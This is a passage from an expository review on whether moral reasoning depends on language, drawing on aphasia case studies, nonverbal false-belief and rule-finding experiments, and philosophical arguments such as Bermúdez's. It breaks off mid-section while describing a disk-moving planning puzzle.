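# Does moral reasoning depend on language? Evidence from aphasia and inner speech

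## What it would mean for morality to depend on language

Aphasia is the loss or impairment of language after brain damage, most often from a stroke. It affects speech, comprehension, reading and writing to varying degrees, and in the worst cases an adult can no longer follow a simple sentence. These cases bear on the old question of whether people use language to judge right and wrong and weigh reasons, or only to report the result. Other evidence comes from deaf people who learned a language late, from healthy adults doing experimental tasks that occupy their inner speech, and more recently from AI systems trained on text.

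Lecours and Joanette (1980), in *Linguistic and other Psychological Aspects of Paroxysmal Aphasia*, described a man they called Brother John, a 50-year-old French-speaking member of a religious order. Twelve to fifteen times a year, an epileptic seizure took away his language for one to eleven hours but left him conscious. At the worst point he could not tell French from a foreign language. One seizure began as his train reached a small Swiss town he had never visited. He collected his suitcases, showed his ticket and found a hotel, where the clerk turned him away with a gesture. At a second hotel he showed his medical bracelet, handed over his passport, pointed out the page the receptionist needed, and went to bed. Later he went down to the restaurant and ordered by pointing at a line on a menu he could not read.

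Other episodes come closer to morality. When friends were due to visit during a spell, he made a colleague understand that the colleague should give them dinner in his place. When the telephone rang, he shouted "Allo!" louder and louder so that the caller would blame the line. He later recalled that, on the day one of the researchers drove him to hospital, he "somehow knew that someone should have informed the janitor" that he was leaving, although he had trouble finding the words even in his head.

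That last thought contains an "ought", which makes it the most interesting detail in the case report, but also the easiest to overrate. Brother John's aphasia was temporary. He told the story of the janitor himself after his language had come back, and during that episode he still had some words, though he had difficulty finding them. In every spell he could also draw on rules he had learned over some fifty years, many of them through language. Lecours and Joanette accepted that he could think and act well in concrete situations, but they were not convinced that he could have sat with his eyes closed and reflected on a treatise by Thomas Aquinas. Most of what people mean by moral reasoning is more abstract than dealing with a hotel desk and less abstract than reflecting on such a treatise.

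### Four claims

"Morality depends on language" can mean at least four things, and writers often run them together.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Adults use language during moral thought | Judgements change when a task with words occupies inner speech, but not when an equally hard task without words does | Judgements stay the same under both tasks |
| Adults cannot think morally without language | People with severe aphasia fail moral tasks that need no words, yet pass equally hard tasks about other things | Even one person with severe aphasia passes such moral tasks |
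| Children need language to acquire moral thought | Deaf children who meet language late lag in moral understanding and catch up as their language grows | Infants, or people who grew up without a language, show the same understanding |
| People need language only to state and justify their judgements | Judgements survive the loss of language while reasons disappear | Judgements themselves change or vanish, even when nobody has to speak |

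Adults may use language to reason about morality without needing it, just as many count on their fingers but can also count without them. They may also have needed language for this as children but no longer need it. Number is the clearest precedent for this second possibility. In *Language Is the Scaffold of the Mind* (Nautilus, 2019), the neuroscientist Anna Ivanova points out that children must learn number words before they can keep track of exact quantities above four, yet adults who lose nearly all their language can still do arithmetic. She compares language to a scaffold that builders need but the finished house does not. Moral thought might work the same way, in which case a study of adults with aphasia would miss its dependence on language in childhood.

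### What the studies measure

Moral thought also involves several abilities, and most experiments measure only one or two of them. Brother John's spells show several separately. His trick on the telephone required theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend, because he meant the caller to form a false belief about the line. Handing his guests to a colleague required planning. Showing his ticket was norm compliance, which means acting in line with a rule, whether or not one can state it. He may have done so purely out of habit. His thought about the janitor was a mild moral judgement, since he decided that somebody had failed to do what they should. Moral justification, giving reasons for a judgement, appears only after his language returned, when he went back to the hotel receptionist and explained himself. The case contains no clear example of moral reasoning,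 in which a person reaches or revises a judgement by weighing considerations.

One test can mix several of these components. In *Normes sociales dans la démence fronto-temporale*, Ehrlé, Cavalier and colleagues (2015) read short scenes aloud to people with frontotemporal dementia, a disease that shrinks the frontal and temporal lobes of the brain. In one scene, a woman mocks a disabled man. The researchers asked whether the act was good or bad, how bad it was on a scale of one to five, why it was bad, and whether it would be all right in a country that had no law against it. Each participant had a sheet with two icons and a row of five dots, so they could in principle have answered the first two questions by pointing. But they had to understand sentences to follow the scene, and produce them to explain why the act was bad.

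The term "moral reasoning" can obscure the difference between making a moral decision and justifying it. Lloyd, Montoya and colleagues (2021), who reviewed 27 studies in *Unravelling moral cognition in acquired brain injury*, used it to mean the ability to give reasons. In two of those studies, adolescents with brain injuries differed from healthy adolescents more in how they explained their decisions than in what they decided. So people can score low on giving reasons and still make fairly ordinary decisions. The result cannot settle what language contributes, because the adolescents did not have aphasia as a group and explaining oneself also takes attention and memory. Clinicians face the same problem when they assess whether a patient is fit to make decisions, because the assessments require speech. Trouble with speaking can affect whether they find the patient capable, according to the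 University of Alberta's *Language challenges can mask decision-making skills in people with aphasia*.

Complying with a norm should also be distinguished from handling a moral conflict, because a person can pass a test of one and fail a test of the other. Capitani, Lozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, excluded studies of cheating from their review on the grounds that these mainly test whether people keep to a rule, not how they handle a conflict over harm.

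### Aphasia, the language network and inner speech

Clinicians classify aphasia by which language abilities are lost and which remain. In global aphasia, as the National Aphasia Association defines it, a person produces few recognisable words, understands little or no speech, and cannot read or write. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently, but they use many wrong or invented words and understand poorly. In Broca's aphasia, speech is sparse and effortful, but comprehension is much better, at least for simple material. People with agrammatic aphasia lose grammar but keep many single words. Milder forms include conduction aphasia, in which people often get the sounds of words wrong, and amnestic aphasia, in which they mainly have trouble finding words. Brother John could pass through global, Wernicke's, conduction and amnestic aphasia in one afternoon. "Severe aphasia" covers cases in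 which a person can barely produce or understand a sentence, whether because they have lost all language or because they have lost grammar.

The damage behind these conditions falls on the language network, a set of brain areas that respond to words and sentences. *The language network as a natural kind* places it along the side of the frontal lobe and the upper and middle parts of the temporal lobe, in the left hemisphere in most people, though its exact location varies a good deal. Ivanova, in *Can we think without language?*, says this network seems distinct from the regions linked to planning, empathy, social reasoning and moral decisions. If so, the separation counts against the idea that adults routinely do their moral thinking in sentences. It is weaker evidence on whether they could think morally without sentences, since separate regions can still rely on each other's output.

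Inner speech is silent talking to oneself. Experimenters cannot hear it, so they rely on people's reports or on indirect tests, such as asking whether the names of two pictured objects rhyme. Brother John said that he lost inner and outer speech to the same degree, so that he could not say to himself any word he could not say aloud. He could still recite long prayers during his spells, and he could also pray silently. The British writer Tom Lubbock, whose language slowly failed because of a brain tumour, wrote that his experience of the world "is not made less by lack of language". He could still write at that point, so his testimony concerns a partial loss.

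### Why one patient can outweigh a correlation

A dissociation is a finding that one ability is intact while another is lost. *Intact first- and second-order false belief reasoning in a patient* reports one in a patient known as PH, who had lost most grammar, including the embedded clauses people use to say what somebody thinks. PH still did almost perfectly on false-belief tasks, which test whether someone can predict what a person with a mistaken belief will do. If an ability requires language, nobody without language can have it, so a single clear exception shows that the ability doesn't require language.

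An exception is clear only if the language loss is deep, the test is free of words, and the patient has no easier way to the right answer. Even a clear exception is little evidence of how common such exceptions are. The abstract of a keynote talk, *Language and thought: residual thought in global aphasia* (2023), describes theory of mind and calculation as surviving in "some people" with global aphasia. That is enough to refute a claim of strict necessity, but it doesn't explain why other patients fail.

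*Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) reports from the group's earlier work that patients with worse language also do worse on complex reasoning tasks such as Raven's Matrices, in which one completes a pattern of shapes. This correlation could mean that reasoning depends on language, but strokes would produce it even if neither ability depended on the other. A stroke cuts off blood to whatever tissue a particular artery feeds, regardless of what that tissue does. A small stroke may damage part of the language network and little else, while a large one damages more of the network and also neighbouring areas that support attention, planning or reasoning. Patients with larger strokes will therefore tend to score lower on both language and reasoning.

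Researchers can partly address this problem by measuring the brain damage. Boston University's *Theory of Mind Deficits in People with Post-Stroke Aphasia* describes a study of 44 people, 34 of whom had scans that measured the volume of their lesions and signs of disease in the brain's small blood vessels. On one of two nonverbal false-belief tasks, 22% did poorly. Most of the 44 had only mild aphasia, so the failures are hard to attribute to a lack of language. This suggests that not every deficit in a person with aphasia is caused by the aphasia.

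Moral judgement can also be atypical when language is intact. Lloyd and colleagues describe five studies of people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes that helps bring emotion into decisions. These people read and answered written dilemmas, and were more willing than others to accept directly harming one person to save several. Intact language is therefore not sufficient for typical moral judgement, though it may still be necessary.

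### Who holds what

Rosemary Varley, who studies aphasia, and the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko see language mainly as a tool for communicating thoughts that people form by other means. In *Language and thought are not the same thing* (Fedorenko and Varley, 2016), they argue from patients and brain scans that many aspects of thought do not depend on language. Both also contributed to the most recent study in this line, *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought* (Kean, Fung and colleagues, 2026). Kean, Fung and colleagues believe that the correlations in aphasia have simpler explanations, and they state that their work does not address how children learn to reason.

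A second group treats language as a support for thinking. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky held that children first speak with others and then turn that speech inwards to guide themselves. The cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan argues that words help people form and hold on to categories, and Baldo and colleagues see a similar role for language in solving problems. *Aphasia from the inside* (2017) goes further and calls language "the major instrument of cognition", while granting that some patients have normal nonverbal abilities and others clearly do not. On this view, aphasia should make moral thought harder but not impossible, and the difficulty should grow as problems become more abstract.

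Some philosophers argue that thinking about reasons requires language. Donald Davidson argued that only a creature that interprets the speech of others can grasp that a belief might be false, and that a creature without this grasp has no beliefs. José Luis Bermúdez accepts that thought about the world is possible without language, but argues that thinking about thoughts requires it. Brother John's telephone trick seems to conflict with Bermúdez's view, unless Brother John merely knew from experience what callers do when someone keeps shouting "Allo!".

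The psychologist Jonathan Haidt holds that moral judgements are mostly quick intuitions, which people justify in words afterwards, largely to persuade one another. If Haidt is right, severe aphasia should spare most moral judgements, but it would still prevent a person from following the arguments others might use to change their mind.

### The missing test

Giving a moral-judgement task to people with severe aphasia would do much to decide between these views, but nobody seems to have done it. Searches of PubMed and the open web in late 2026 found no such study. Fedorenko and Varley's list of abilities preserved in global aphasia includes arithmetic, logic, music and navigation, but no moral task. None of the 27 studies that Lloyd and colleagues collected chose its participants for aphasia, even though "stroke" was one of the search terms. Thirteen of the 27 used written text and four used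 interviews. The four that relied on pictures scored young people on the reasons they gave. Capitani and colleagues found 17 studies of neurodegenerative disease, but their table lists no group with primary progressive aphasia, the form of frontotemporal dementia that affects language first. Their search required the word "neurodegenerative", so it may have missed studies of such groups.

Much of the gap exists because the tests require language, which rules out the patients who could best answer the question. Ehrlé and colleagues had to leave out five patients because their speech or comprehension was too poor for the task. Of the seven they kept, only one had primary progressive aphasia.

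This looks like a practical obstacle rather than one of principle. In Kean and colleagues' study, two people with severe aphasia completed tasks that required them to discover a hidden rule. A moral version could show silent scenes in which someone harms or helps another person, on purpose or by accident, and let the participant point to a verdict. The nearest existing work is *Moral judgement by the disconnected left and right cerebral hemispheres* (Steckler, Hamlin and colleagues, 2017), which studied how the two halves of the brain weigh intentions after surgeons have cut the main connection between them. Split-brain patients have not lost language, but the surgery leaves one half of the brain with much less of it than the other.

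## Logic and other people's beliefs in severe aphasia

Researchers have not tested moral judgement itself in people with severe aphasia, but they have tested two abilities it often draws on. The first is logic, which people need in order to apply a general rule to a new case or to give up a rule that a case contradicts. The second is working out what another person believed and intended, which people need in order to tell an accident from an attack. Both abilities survive in some people who can barely understand a sentence. However, this evidence comes from a handful of patients, and groups with milder or progressive aphasia do worse at reasoning about beliefs than those patients' results would suggest.

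### Finding a hidden rule

Kean and colleagues tested two men, SA (aged 78) and GS (aged 50), with extensive damage to the left frontal and temporal lobes. Neither could reliably work out who did what to whom in a sentence such as "The diver splashed the dolphin". Either could splash the other, so only the grammar shows which one did. On several tests of grammar, both men scored at or near chance.

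The main task used lists of numbers. The researchers showed an input list and an output list, and the participant had to find the rule that turned one into the other. Suppose that [5 7] becomes [7 5 7]. At least three rules fit:

- Copy the last number to the front.
- Reverse the list, then add the original last number at the end.
- Reverse the list, then run forwards again from the original second number, so that the result reads the same in both directions.

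The next input is [8 6 3]. The first rule gives [3 8 6 3], the second gives [3 6 8 3] and the third gives [3 6 8 6 3], which is correct. A participant who wrote either of the others learns that it was wrong and has to look for a better rule. Other problems involved adding two to every number, deleting repeats or rotating the list.

The patients worked on paper and moved on to a new rule after four correct answers in a row. SA found 19 of 25 rules and GS found 39 of 40. Neither score was unusual compared with those of 40 healthy people of similar age who did the same kind of problem. On a standard test of completing patterns of shapes, SA got 25 of 30 right and GS got 26, which were 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages.

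The men could also convey some of the rules they had found. GS sketched "reverse the numbers" and a rule that inserts each number's position after it. According to an MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences news article on the study, the patients also used gestures. People usually justify an answer in words, but GS partly justified his with sketches. It is much less clear whether anyone could sketch a moral reason, such as that somebody had made a promise.

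*Global aphasia and the language of thought* (Adams, 2020) summarises earlier work on arithmetic that fits these results. SA and two other men could not tell "The man chased the dog" from "The dog chased the man", yet they could tell 7 − 2 from 2 − 7. One of them, PR, could solve 50 − ((4 + 7) × 4). So they could still keep track of order, and of one operation nested inside another, though they could no longer do this with sentences.

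Adams also describes a 1973 study in which seven people with global aphasia learned to use paper shapes as symbols. Most learned a symbol for negation and could use it to mark that two objects were not the same. The first symbols took about a month to learn, and later ones went faster. The study is useful because it concerns global aphasia, whereas SA and GS are severely agrammatic. But the patients were learning something like a small language, so their success is weaker evidence that they could reason without one.

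Kean and colleagues' patients did not do a purely deductive task, which would require working out what must follow from given premises. Such tasks usually consist of sentences, and completing a pattern of shapes requires guessing the rule as well as deduction. This gap matters for moral reasoning because applying a general principle to a particular act is partly deduction.

### What the language network does during reasoning

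Brain scans of healthy adults, who can read the problems, partly fill this gap. Kean and colleagues first located each person's language network by comparing its activity while the person read sentences with its activity while they read strings of made-up words. They then measured how the same areas responded to logic, each time comparing a condition that needed more reasoning with one that needed less.

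The deductive problems began with a premise such as "If the block is large, then it is not yellow." In the easier version, the participant learns that the block is large and judges whether it follows that it is not yellow. In the harder version, the participant learns that the block is yellow and has to infer that it cannot be large. Both versions require about the same amount of reading, so any extra brain activity in the harder one should come from the deduction.

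| Comparison | People scanned | Extra response of the language network (% signal change) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences over made-up words | 29 | 1.55 | below 0.0001 |
| Finding a rule over applying a known rule | 17 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Harder over easier deductions | 23 | −0.04 | 0.71 |
| Harder over easier shape patterns | 17 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The language network was active during the deductions, as expected when people read, but its activity did not increase when the deductions became harder. This held even when half the problems used invented words, as in "If the tep is ag". Finding a rule produced a small but statistically reliable response, which Kean and colleagues give little weight because activity while people searched for a rule was no higher than when they read made-up words.

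That small response could mean that healthy people sometimes put a guess into words while they look for a rule, but a scan cannot show whether doing so helps them. SA and GS provide better evidence on that question, because they found the rules about as well as other people did, despite damage to most of that network.

The scans are also a reason for caution in extending the result to morality. Finding rules and completing patterns engaged the multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas that respond to many kinds of difficult task. The deductions engaged other areas in the same lobes. If two forms of logic depend on different parts of the brain, success at logic is weak evidence that a person can weigh a promise against somebody's welfare.

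Kean and colleagues acknowledge that two patients is a small sample. They wanted only people with profound language loss, which is rare, because people with milder aphasia might reason with the language they had left. Their results concern only adults. They also accept that words can help adults reason by letting them record intermediate results, much as diagrams and written numerals do.

### A false-belief task without words

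Most false-belief tasks tell a story and then ask about it, so a person with severe aphasia may fail only because they could not follow the story. *Assessing the integrity of the cognitive processes involved in belief reasoning* (Biervoye, Meert and colleagues, 2018) describes two versions that use short videos without speech and require only pointing.

In one version, a man puts a green object in one of two boxes while a woman watches. She leaves the room, and he moves the object to the other box. When she returns, the participant points to the box she will open first. The participant has seen where the object really is and has to set that knowledge aside.

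In the other version, the camera angle hides which of the two boxes contains the object, but the woman can see it. She leaves, and the man swaps the boxes. She comes back and puts a pink marker on one of them to help the participant, who has to find the object. The participant must realise that she did not see the swap, so her marker is on the wrong box. Nobody asks the participant what the woman believes, so the participant has to think of that unprompted.

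A person could get these trials right by always choosing the box without the marker. To detect this strategy, the researchers included trials in which the man lifts the boxes but puts them back in the same places. Other trials only require the participant to remember where the object was and follow the swap. Someone who fails those as well probably has trouble with memory or attention, which would also make the belief trials hard.

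A person can fail one version of the task and pass the other. WBA, a man with damage mainly to the right frontal lobe, did worse than chance when he knew where the object was, because he kept pointing to its real location. He did better than chance when he did not know where it was. He could work out what someone else believed, but had trouble when he had to set aside his own knowledge.

### Beliefs and intentions in severe aphasia

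SA has taken part in research for more than three decades. In a study published in 2000, which Adams describes, Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal tested whether he understood false beliefs. They showed him containers with unexpected contents, such as a pillbox full of buttons, and asked what another person would think was inside and what was really there.

The difficulty was getting the question across to SA. The researchers first had him guess how many balls were in a bag while they showed him a card with a thought bubble and the word "think". He then counted the balls in front of a second card with the word "really" on it. With these cards as prompts, he answered well above chance, though not perfectly. Another man with severe agrammatic aphasia, MR, later got five out of five on similar questions about picture strips.

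SA also did well at working out causes. One picture showed a car that had crashed into a tree, and he had to choose the likely cause from an alcoholic drink, a helicopter and an axe. Tracing harm to its cause is another part of deciding who is to blame.

Adams worries that once the patients understood a question, they might have held it in mind in words. Varley told him that explaining the tasks had taken a lot of gesture and drawing, which suggests that words alone were not enough. A simpler problem with SA's test is that he could have learned to respond to the "think" card by naming whatever the container normally holds, without considering what anybody believed.

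PH, the patient who had lost the embedded clauses that people use to report beliefs, took a test that makes such a shortcut much harder. Apperly, Samson and Humphreys (2009) report in *Studies of adults can inform accounts of theory of mind development* that he made only one error across the two kinds of video. They then tested him on second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what another person believes.

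In this task, a man shows a woman, the helper, which of two identical white cylinders contains a green object. A second woman, the searcher, cannot see which cylinder it is in, and neither can PH. The helper then pretends to leave. PH can see that she is still in the room, but the searcher cannot. The man swaps the cylinders. The helper pretends to come back and indicates one of them. PH then has to predict where the searcher will look.

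The helper saw the swap, so she indicates the right cylinder. But the searcher thinks the helper was outside and missed it, so she will assume the helper is mistaken and choose the wrong cylinder. PH made no errors. He had to predict where the searcher would look on every trial, so the researchers could explain this once at the start instead of asking a new question each time. Many filler and control trials made it difficult to succeed by following a fixed rule.

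In English, a description of the searcher's state of mind would be something like "She thinks that the helper thinks that it is on the left." That sentence has two embedded clauses, and PH could not understand a description of a false belief that had only one. He still understood verbs such as "think" and "know". His case shows that an adult can reason about beliefs without the grammar for describing them, though a critic can object that he and similar patients keep many words and perhaps some inner speech.

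In *From understanding to mindreading*, by contrast, a study of 39 children aged four to six, only language predicted how well the children understood second-order beliefs. To explain such differences, Apperly and colleagues compare language to scaffolding, as Ivanova does for number. They compare executive function (the ability to hold information in mind, switch attention and suppress a wrong response) to cement, because adults still need it.

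Interacting with another person is harder than watching a film of someone else's mistake. Willems, Benn and colleagues (2011), in *Communicating without a functioning language system*, studied four people with global or severe agrammatic aphasia as they played a game with a partner. The game used two tokens on a board of nine squares. Only one player, the sender, knew where both tokens had to end up. The sender could convey this to the other player, the receiver, only by how they moved their own token, for example by pausing on a square before going on.

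The players had no ready-made signals, so the sender had to invent one that the receiver would understand, and the receiver had to recognise that a movement was meant as a message. The patients could do both. Adams gives the results for one of them, ST, who succeeded on 80% of turns as sender and 79% as receiver. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing intent-based judgement, since the players had to work out what somebody meant by an action. However, all the intentions were cooperative, and none concerned harm.

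### Groups in which many people fail

Many people with mild aphasia find this task difficult, even though people with such severe aphasia can do it. In the Boston University study, 22% failed the version with the marker, and 36% did poorly on the version in which they knew where the object was. The severity of their aphasia did not predict their scores. Signs of small-vessel disease may have predicted them, but the researchers describe that analysis as exploratory.

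These people's failures were not linked to the severity of their aphasia, which counts against the idea that they failed because they had lost language. This is not conclusive, because a study with few severe cases could easily miss a problem that appears only when language is nearly gone.

The difference between 22% and 36% is also hard to interpret. The researchers adapted their tasks from Biervoye and colleagues, who set a pass mark for each task from healthy people's scores. Healthy people aged 50 to 64 averaged 6.85 out of 8 on the version with the marker and 7.88 on the other. Their scores also varied more on the version with the marker, so a person of that age counts as impaired at 4 or below on that version but at 6 or below on the other. Somebody who scored 5 on both would pass the version with the marker and fail the other. If the Boston researchers used similar pass marks, the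 higher failure rate may not mean that their participants had special trouble setting aside their own knowledge.

Failures of this kind are common after strokes in general. In *Social cognitive function in stroke survivors*, Davlasheridze, Rafsten and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier meta-analysis that found moderate to large deficits in theory of mind. In their own review of 62 studies, they found that aphasia was a common reason for excluding people. So stroke survivors often have trouble understanding other people's beliefs, even in research that tends to leave out those with aphasia.

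*Theory of mind deficits in non-fluent primary progressive aphasia* (Peristeri, Durrleman and colleagues, 2025) poses the more serious challenge. Its 14 Greek-speaking participants had a form of dementia that gradually destroys grammar. They watched silent stories and pressed a button to say whether the ending made sense. The right answer depended on a character's false belief in some stories and only on physical cause and effect in others.

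The patients did about as well as 20 healthy people on the physical stories, with 86% correct against 88%. On the belief stories they got 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while the healthy group again scored 88%. The patients plainly understood the task and could follow a silent film.

Patients who were better at repeating sentences such as "The nurses said that the flight of the doctor is delayed" also did better on the belief stories, but their ability to repeat other complex sentences of the same length did not predict their scores. Peristeri and colleagues take this as a sign that the mind may use similar structures for embedded clauses and for false beliefs.

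PH's results are hard to reconcile with that conclusion, since he could not understand these clauses but still answered almost perfectly. There are also reasons to be cautious about the correlation. All 14 patients scored between 4 and 10 out of 33 on the crucial sentences, so it rests on differences of a few points among people who had nearly all lost the construction. When the researchers considered each measure alone, a working memory test, in which participants compared each digit with the one two places before it, predicted the belief scores slightly better than grammar did. They calculated that executive function mediated about three quarters of the link between grammar and beliefs.

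### Why PH passes and others fail

Differences in the patients' brain damage probably explain most of this. Apperly and colleagues describe three people who failed the version with the marker although they passed the memory trials. They also failed a similar puzzle about an outdated photograph, which did not involve anyone's beliefs. Their injuries overlapped around the left temporo-parietal junction, which lies next to the rear part of the language network. A large stroke can easily damage both areas, whereas PH's injury may have spared what he needed for the task.

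Progressive aphasia makes such a separation less likely because the disease keeps spreading. Belief stories also require a person to keep in mind both what happened and a character's conflicting belief about it, which slows even healthy adults. Poor working memory could therefore impair a person's understanding of belief stories but not of physical ones.

Time may also matter. SA has lived with aphasia for decades, whereas Peristeri and colleagues' patients had been ill for about two and a half years and were getting worse. If adults ordinarily use words to keep track of who believes what, a patient with a stable injury might have time to learn to do it without them, but one with a progressive disease might not.

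One experiment with healthy adults is consistent with that idea. Apperly and colleagues report that Newton and de Villiers found in 2007 that people did worse on a nonverbal false-belief task when they had to repeat speech at the same time. Tapping out rhythms interfered much less. Apperly and colleagues are not persuaded, because the rhythm task left pauses in which people could think and may have demanded less memory. Kean and colleagues raise similar objections to this whole line of research.

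None of this explains why one kind of clause predicted belief scores when other equally long and complex sentences did not. With only 14 patients, the result could be chance. Or some adults may rely on the grammar of "she thinks that" when they have it, even though PH shows that a person can manage without it. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same patients as their grammar declines and scan their brains to see what else the disease is destroying.

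### Bermúdez on thoughts about thoughts

In *Thinking without Words* (2003), Bermúdez argues that thinking about thoughts requires language, for example when a person asks whether a belief is true or whether one claim supports another.

Bermúdez argues that to examine a thought in this way, a person must hold it in mind in a form they are conscious of. The form must also show how the thought is put together, because whether one thought follows from another depends on their structure. He concludes that only the sentences of an ordinary language meet both conditions. Some philosophers believe that the brain computes in an inner code, a "language of thought". Such a code would have the right structure, but nobody is conscious of it. People are conscious of mental images, but a picture of a wet street does not distinguish "The street is wet" from "If it has rained, the street is wet".

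The argument matters for morality because considering a reason means thinking about how one thought bears on another. If Bermúdez is right, someone without sentences could still help a person because that person was in pain, but could not ask themselves whether the pain was a good enough reason to break a promise. Severe aphasia would then leave habits and quick moral judgements in place but remove much of moral reasoning.

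Bermúdez applies the same argument to beliefs, since attributing a belief to somebody means thinking about a thought. PH's success on the second-order task is therefore evidence against Bermúdez's argument. It nearly refutes a related theory, that people represent false beliefs using embedded clauses. The evidence against Bermúdez is weaker because his argument requires sentences of some kind, not embedded clauses in particular. PH might have held a simple phrase such as "object left" in mind and connected it with the searcher.

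SA would test that reply better than PH. Varley and Siegal found no sign that he could "formulate propositions in speech or writing", so it is hard to see which sentences he could have been using. But his belief tasks were simpler than PH's, and he might have used the shortcut with the cards to solve them. A patient with SA's degree of language loss who passed PH's second-order task would be much stronger evidence than either man alone.

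A defender of Bermúdez could also say that PH tracked what people had seen without thinking about their beliefs as beliefs. This explanation works for simple tasks, in which people look for things where they last saw them. It is strained for the second-order task, where PH had to predict the searcher's behaviour from her mistaken view of what the helper had seen. Anyone who can make that prediction has something very close to the idea of a false belief.

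Nobody has tested the claim about reasons in these patients, so there is less evidence against it. PH predicted what the searcher would do, but he did not have to judge whether her mistake was reasonable. Her mistake was reasonable, since she had apparently watched the helper leave. People distinguish reasonable from unreasonable mistakes when they blame a careless driver more than one who could not have known that the road was icy. A test without words could compare a searcher who was deceived with one who failed to look.

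Kean and colleagues' patients come somewhat closer to examining reasons, since they gave up hypotheses that the evidence contradicted. Bermúdez could reply that people can change their minds in response to evidence without thinking about the beliefs they are changing. GS's sketches are harder to reconcile with his view, because GS was conscious of them, they showed the structure of a rule, and GS could in principle have checked one against the next list of numbers. At least for simple rules, a diagram may serve some of the functions that Bermúdez thinks only sentences can serve.

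### From reading intentions to judging them

Adults usually judge a deliberate injury more harshly than an accidental one. If severe aphasia destroyed the ability to work out beliefs and intentions, patients would have to judge actions by their results alone. The cases of SA, MR, PH and the four players of the board game make it unlikely that losing language generally destroys this ability, so they remove one reason to expect severe aphasia to impair moral judgement.

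An individual patient who does badly on the belief videos might still misjudge an accident, whether the cause is aphasia, poor working memory or damage near the language network. A nonverbal test of moral judgement would need control trials like those of Biervoye and colleagues to distinguish people who misread the agent's intention from those who read it correctly but judged it differently.

Working out what somebody intended is also only part of judging them. In the first box video, a man moves an object while a woman is out of the room. A patient who passes the test knows that she will open the wrong box. The patient's answer will be the same whether he thinks the man has played a mean trick on her or sees nothing wrong with it.

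## Problem-solving, planning and abstract categories that suffer in aphasia

A few people with severe aphasia reason well, but groups of people with aphasia usually do worse than people without it. They find fewer hidden rules when sorting cards, make more mistakes when putting pictures in order, and take longer to match pictures that share only an abstract link. These results are the best evidence that losing language harms thought. The tasks measure abilities that people need in order to carry out a commitment, change their mind about a case, or see that two very different acts are both unfair, though none of the tasks is about right and wrong.

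### Arranging pictures and sorting cards

Baldo and colleagues analysed the records of 60 people who had each had a single left-hemisphere stroke. Thirty-seven had aphasia, and 23 scored in the normal range on a standard language test. All had done two picture tasks from a widely used intelligence test. In one, the person puts shuffled pictures, such as the stages of cooking a meal, in an order that tells a story. In the other, they point to whatever is missing from a drawing, such as a number on a keypad. Both tasks require attention and good eyesight but not speech. Arranging the pictures takes more reasoning, because the person has to work out how one event leads to the next, so the researchers expected aphasia to impair performance more on that task.

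| Task | People with aphasia | People without aphasia | Reliable difference after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging pictures into a story | 34.8% | 60.8% | Yes |
| Finding the missing part | 49.0% | 68.5% | No |
| Matching photographs of faces | 81% | 84% | No |

The story task was the only one on which the two groups still differed after controlling for age, education, time since the stroke and lesion size.

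The contrast is less sharp than this suggests. The people with aphasia were 26 points behind on the story task and almost 20 points behind on finding the missing part. The researchers tested each gap separately, but not whether one was larger than the other. By the test's age norms, more of the people with aphasia were impaired at finding the missing part (18.9%) than at the story task (13.5%). Matching faces is a cleaner comparison, but both groups found it fairly easy, which leaves less room for a difference to appear.

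The results for card sorting are stronger. One study tested 81 people with left-hemisphere strokes, 46 of whom had aphasia. Each card shows one to four coloured shapes, and the person matches it to one of four key cards by colour, shape or number. The examiner doesn't say which rule applies, only whether each match is correct. After a set number of cards, the examiner changes the rule without warning. The person therefore has to find a rule, keep it in mind, notice that it has stopped working and give it up.

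People with aphasia completed 2.6 of the six sorts on average, against 4.4 for the others, and controlling for lesion size did not change the result. Seven people with severe comprehension problems scored worst, and none of them completed more than one sort. Five had Wernicke's aphasia and two had transcortical sensory aphasia, in which people understand poorly but can still repeat what they hear. Four of the five with Wernicke's aphasia completed one sort, so they had understood the task well enough to find the first rule, but they did not complete a second. Giving up a rule that no longer fits is also part of moral reasoning, for example when someone who thinks lying is always wrong meets a case in which a lie would save a life.

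### Why comprehension matters most

Baldo and colleagues also compared the reasoning scores with four language scores. Comprehension correlated with card sorting at 0.46 and with picture arrangement at 0.27. Fluency and naming were not reliably related to either task. Repetition was related to picture arrangement but not to card sorting.

People who speak haltingly may still know exactly which words they want and be able to say them silently, whereas people who cannot connect words with their meanings probably can't produce meaningful inner speech. If people solve these puzzles partly by talking to themselves ("not colour, so try shape"), poor comprehension should impair sorting more than halting speech does, and it did. The two people with transcortical sensory aphasia add a little support, since they could repeat words but still sorted badly. Repeating words silently may not help much if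 the words have lost their meaning.

However, the correlations are modest. Comprehension accounts for about a fifth of the remaining variation in card sorting (a correlation of 0.46) and about 7% in the picture stories (0.27). The comprehension test also includes commands with several steps, which a person has to remember while carrying them out. Card sorting requires the same kind of memory and attention, so part of its correlation with comprehension may have nothing to do with language.

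A comparison of two groups with different language problems also counts against one version of the inner-speech explanation, that reasoning depends on keeping words in short-term memory. *Varieties of semantic 'access' deficit in Wernicke's aphasia and semantic aphasia* reports that people with Wernicke's aphasia could barely repeat back any digits, while almost half of the 13 people with semantic aphasia, who have trouble using word meanings flexibly, performed normally. The Wernicke's group should therefore have reasoned worse, but the two groups did not differ on Raven's Matrices or on a rule-finding test. Both showed signs of poor executive control. With such small groups, the study could have missed a moderate difference, but the result suggests that short-term memory for words isn't the main reason these patients reason badly.

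### Planning a sequence of moves

The usual laboratory test of planning is a puzzle with disks on poles, whose two main versions are the Tower of Hanoi and the Tower of London. The player has to move the disks one at a time until they match a target. *Planning Following Stroke* (Andrews, Halford and colleagues, 2014) used a version with four disks. At the start, yellow is on top of white on the left pole, and blue is on top of black on the right pole. One target has all four on the right pole, with yellow on top, then white, blue and black. White has to reach the right pole before yellow, but yellow is on top of it, so the player must temporarily put yellow on the middle pole, move white, and then move yellow onto white. Harder problems take up to nine moves and contain several such detours.

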